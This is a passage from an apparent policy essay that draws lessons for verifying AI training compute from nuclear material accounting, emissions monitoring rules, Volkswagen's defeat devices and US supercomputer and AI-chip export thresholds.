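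At each site, the operator and the inspectors calculate a material balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 560 at the end. It has 40 kilograms unaccounted for.

If the plutonium comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the balance should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, so it handles liquids and powders, and its balance is never exactly zero. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) at such plants. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

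The amount a thief could take is larger still. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can't act until the gap exceeds about 130 kilograms. For a 95% chance of detection, the missing amount has to be

3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg ≈ 33 significant quantities

Calculating the balance every month helps detect a sudden theft, because 1% of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kilograms. But material still inside the pipes adds some error, and the monthly balances may never reveal someone who takes a little each time.

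The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras to show which material nobody has touched since the last measurement. Some seals log every opening electronically. When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the IAEA measures the material again rather than concluding that someone has stolen it.

Chips are easier to count than dissolved plutonium because each one is a separate, identifiable item. An inventory of a declared hall of 10,000 accelerators should leave none unaccounted for, and an inspector can seal the ones in storage. The number of operations those chips perform has to be estimated, as the amount of plutonium in a solution does. A standard should therefore allow almost no error in the chip count of a declared building and keep wide margins for FLOP.

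Plutonium has a different advantage in that it persists, so inspectors can search for a missing kilogram years after the accounts go wrong. Computing leaves behind only records and any copies of the model that the developer saved.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan's nuclear complex at Tokai has had to look for missing plutonium more than once. In 1994 an American campaign group wanted a fuel plant there shut because 70 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for (*Japan's missing plutonium*, The Independent, 1994). Officials said the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material (*PU no longer unaccounted for?*, Nuclear Monitor, 1994).

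The larger case involved Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government said that the plutonium extracted there since 1977 was 206 kilograms less than it should have been (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms, so the shortfall was about 3% of output, enough for 25 bombs. By April the government had revised the shortfall to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

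The IAEA explained that the plant had not adequately measured the plutonium going into waste storage, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003). The agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any.

The disputed figure at Tokai was the gap between the amount of plutonium the plant should have extracted, according to a calculation, and the amount it did extract. A regulator makes much the same comparison when checking a training run's design total against its hardware total. More than two-thirds of the gap disappeared when officials revised their figures, without any plutonium being moved. The remaining 59 kilograms was less than 1% of output but still more than seven significant quantities. Random errors should mostly cancel out over 25 years, so a gap that persists suggests a steady bias, such as poor measurement of waste.

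The IAEA had been inspecting the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan to sample the old waste only in 1996, 19 years later. A compute standard should set a deadline for explaining a discrepancy so that a developer can't leave one open that long. It should also give the regulator measurements independent of the developer's. UN News reported that the IAEA expected Japan's corrected amounts to match its independent data, which it couldn't have judged from the operator's two totals alone.

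Small gaps also need a running total. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of the nuclear industry, points out that a plant's gap can stay below 8 kilograms every year and still exceed that amount over several years. Similarly, if 2% of a company's GPU-hours are unexplained in every report, the total over a year equals about a week of the whole fleet's time.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

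A material balance covers only declared material. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons before 1991, partly in buildings next to the ones that IAEA inspectors visited. Other governments found out only after defeating it in the first Gulf War. Baker says Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the IAEA's standard inspections failed to detect.

The standard agreements weren't designed to find secret sites. Baker collects several explanations from experts, including that negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to report such sites and that governments wouldn't have accepted inspectors with wide access.

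In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement that each country can choose to sign. It adds three main powers:

- The country declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material.
- Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice.
- With some exceptions, inspectors can take samples anywhere in the country.

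The samples are valuable because enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which a laboratory can find on a cloth wiped across a surface. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. The closest may be the traces that Will Depue found in published model weights, but those identify a type of chip and can only be found once a developer releases the model.

A compute treaty could copy the wider declarations more easily. Its declarations could cover chip factories, server makers and large new power connections, as the nuclear ones cover mines and centrifuge workshops.

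An undeclared computing site would be weaker evidence of cheating than an undeclared nuclear site, though. Baker notes that countries generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility. An undeclared room of GPUs might belong to an animation studio or a weather service that forgot to report it. Baker counts dual use as a similarity between the two fields, which is fair for reactors and centrifuges, but chips have a far wider range of lawful uses.

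The IAEA also separates its conclusions about declared and undeclared material, and a compute inspectorate should do the same. Figures from Hiroshima for Peace, which match Baker's for 2021, show the difference:

| IAEA conclusion | Countries |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 72 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; evaluation of undeclared material unfinished | 60 |
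| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no Additional Protocol in force | 45 |

If inspectors gave all 177 countries the same certificate, readers would assume that someone had ruled out secret sites in each of them.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, looked at treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, the size of arsenals and nuclear tests. For each type of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. He is cautiously optimistic that inspectors could do as well with rules on large-scale AI training.

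He argues that the main objections to AI inspections are ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies would fear for their secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under a later treaty, New START, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid the design. Inspections cost money, but the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was only about $150 million. Governments would lack legal precedents, but the IAEA began with research reactors and took on larger tasks over decades.

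The optimism depends on someone developing a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what they compute, and on governments setting up an early, incomplete system that they can strengthen later. There is still no such way to check chips, because important parts of the secure hardware don't exist. Any government can set up the early system if it starts with large declared data centres.

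Baker's history suggests that an early compute monitoring system most needs an agreement that lets its inspectorate add instruments and types of site without every country ratifying the change. The IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but wider access required countries to ratify a new agreement, which took years longer and still leaves gaps.

The good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Baker acknowledges that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. He knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued weapons while applying it. Inspectors detected undeclared activity there, but tips from governments helped them find at least some of the sites. The record also omits any violations that nobody has discovered.

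*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical of the comparison with nuclear verification. It argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. It adds that research into the inner workings of models is not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

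This is a strong objection to a treaty about how models behave. It is weaker against Baker's proposal, which has inspectors check hardware, because chips and electricity are physical and can be counted. But even a perfect count of operations would be a worse measure of danger than a weight of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous today as it was decades ago, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of three each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the IAEA would have to cut the significant quantity from eight kilograms to about 300 grams after three years.

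### Power stations and missing data

American power stations measure their own emissions, and the rules make careless measurement expensive. Under the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, a plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Instruments in the chimney measure the gas continuously. Every quarter, the plant sends its hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them.

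Power-plant staff check the emissions instruments each day against gas of a known concentration. Once or twice a year, testers put separate equipment in the same chimney and compare at least nine pairs of readings, which normally have to agree within 10%. A plant whose readings agree within 7.5% needs only one such test a year. If a plant's instrument reads consistently low, the plant has to adjust later readings upwards, but it can't adjust them downwards if the instrument reads high.

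When a power plant's instrument breaks, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* (2013) requires the plant to supply a substitute figure for the missing hours. For sulphur dioxide, the substitute depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the instrument has been over roughly the past year of operation.

| Hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
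| At least 95% | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90–95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80–90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

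A single short monitor fault costs an operator almost nothing, but an operator whose monitor is often broken has to buy allowances for pollution it may never have emitted. EPA (2021) examined 181 million hourly values from 3,963 boilers and turbines for 2015 to 2019, and found that plants had measured 99.4% of them. The share of values that were substituted ranged from 0.2% for oxygen to 1.1% for gas flow. About 42% of the substitutes came from the harshest group of formulas.

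These figures cover how often the instruments worked and not how accurate they were. There is also no matching group of plants without the rule, so nobody can say how much of the 99.4% it explains. The incentive is still clear, and a compute standard can copy it cheaply:

> For hours without a valid utilisation record, the operator shall use the average of the hours before and after if the gap is shorter than a day, the highest value of the previous 30 days if it is shorter than a week, and peak speed otherwise. GPU-hours without a workload label count as training.

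Suppose a developer trains for 100 days at 40% utilisation and loses the records for ten consecutive days. Counting those days at peak speed raises the reported total by 15%.

A power station pays for every additional ton, but a developer far above a FLOP threshold loses nothing by reporting 15% more, so the clause would mostly affect developers just below the threshold. The incentive would be much stronger under a cap on research compute, where each unlabelled hour would use up part of the company's allowance.

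The chimney instrument also measures the gas that the law limits, whereas a power meter in a data centre measures only electricity, which is an unreliable guide to the number of operations.

Rules this strict need an exception for emergencies. In April 2020 the EPA temporarily changed the substitution rules for plants whose quality tests were late because of COVID-19, according to its *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*. Otherwise a plant with a working instrument might have had to report inflated emissions because testers couldn't travel. A compute standard could let the regulator suspend the penalty values for a fixed period if the regulator publishes the reason.

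### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators, by contrast, tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote engine software that detected a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The EPA later said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

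In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests in California. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after officials refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

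The laboratory's instruments worked, but the car's software could detect when the car was being tested. An inspector who visits a data centre on an agreed date has the same problem, because the operator can pause a training run during the visit. Meters that run all year and unannounced checks avoid this problem. The BMW's normal results made it unlikely that a faulty instrument explained the Volkswagens' results. An inspector who suspects one data centre should likewise take the same measurements at a similar one for comparison.

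Outsiders could do this because anyone can obtain a car and drive it, but they have no such access to a frontier developer's cluster. A compute standard would have to create that access by law, for instance by letting accredited university researchers install their own meters at a few sites each year.

### Supercomputers and the moving threshold

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, where they could help design weapons. Officials measured a computer by its "composite theoretical performance", a figure calculated from its design and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that this figure indicated a machine's raw speed, not its actual performance on a given application.

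The threshold for civilian buyers in those countries rose five times in less than three years:

| Date of the policy or announcement | Licence threshold, civilian buyers |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over the six years it grew 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. In December 2003 the general control level, which follows a list agreed with other governments, rose from 28,000 to 190,000 in a single step, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

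The government's main reason for the 2002 increase was that it could no longer control slower machines. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the government expected ordinary manufacturers to sell computers with 32 Intel processors and argued that buyers could connect many small computers to match a large one. The auditors concluded that the government hadn't adequately justified the increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) says the official report focused on the availability of such computers. An earlier GAO report explains that Congress had also asked for an assessment of what buyers could do with machines at the new level and how this would affect national security.

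Both sides had a point. A rule that nobody can enforce is useless, but being widely sold doesn't make a computer harmless. Anyone who revises a compute threshold should have to assess separately what someone can do with that amount of compute and whether the regulator can still control it. Legislators would then at least know when they are giving up control of something dangerous.

The export rules also depended on exporters to judge their customers. In another report titled *Export Controls*, this one on the 1996 policy, GAO found that exporters had trouble telling civilian from military buyers in China. It also found incomplete records of who had bought machines above 2,000 MTOPS. Buyers were hard to tell apart because the computers had many lawful uses, as AI chips do now, and raising or lowering the MTOPS threshold wouldn't have changed that.

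#### A new formula

By 2006 the measure itself was out of date. It was difficult to calculate and ranked modern computers badly, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, had agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance:

adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

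The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The result is in "weighted teraflops", or trillions of operations per second after weighting. This measure was easier to calculate, but the argument about where to set the threshold continued. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's explanation still didn't fully meet Congress's requirements.

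The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited scientific simulation. AI training uses much shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second but 989 trillion 16-bit ones, so the formula would leave out most of the computing power that makes the chip useful for AI.

#### Total processing performance

US controls on AI chips therefore use "total processing performance" (TPP):

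TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Officials take the highest result among the formats that the chip supports and leave out the doubled speeds that depend on sparsity. For the H100:

- 16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Since October 2023, the main control has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100 has more than three times that, and the older A100 just exceeds it at 312 × 16 ≈ 5,000. A second test covers less powerful chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

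Multiplying by the number of bits gives the H100 the same score in either format, which removes the ambiguity in BIS's proposed threshold for clusters. A standard could use TPP to compare the capacity of different chips, but it shouldn't weight training compute by number of bits, for the reasons given earlier for counting all number formats equally.

Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, shows how a limit on a single measure shapes a chip's design. Its TPP is 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400 in the 2023 rules for less densely built chips. But it reads about 4 terabytes a second from memory, more than the H100's 3.35, which makes it well suited to generating text. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. A standard that limits computing capacity should therefore record memory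 and connection speeds alongside TPP from the start, even if only TPP triggers a duty, so that the regulator has the data when it needs a second test.
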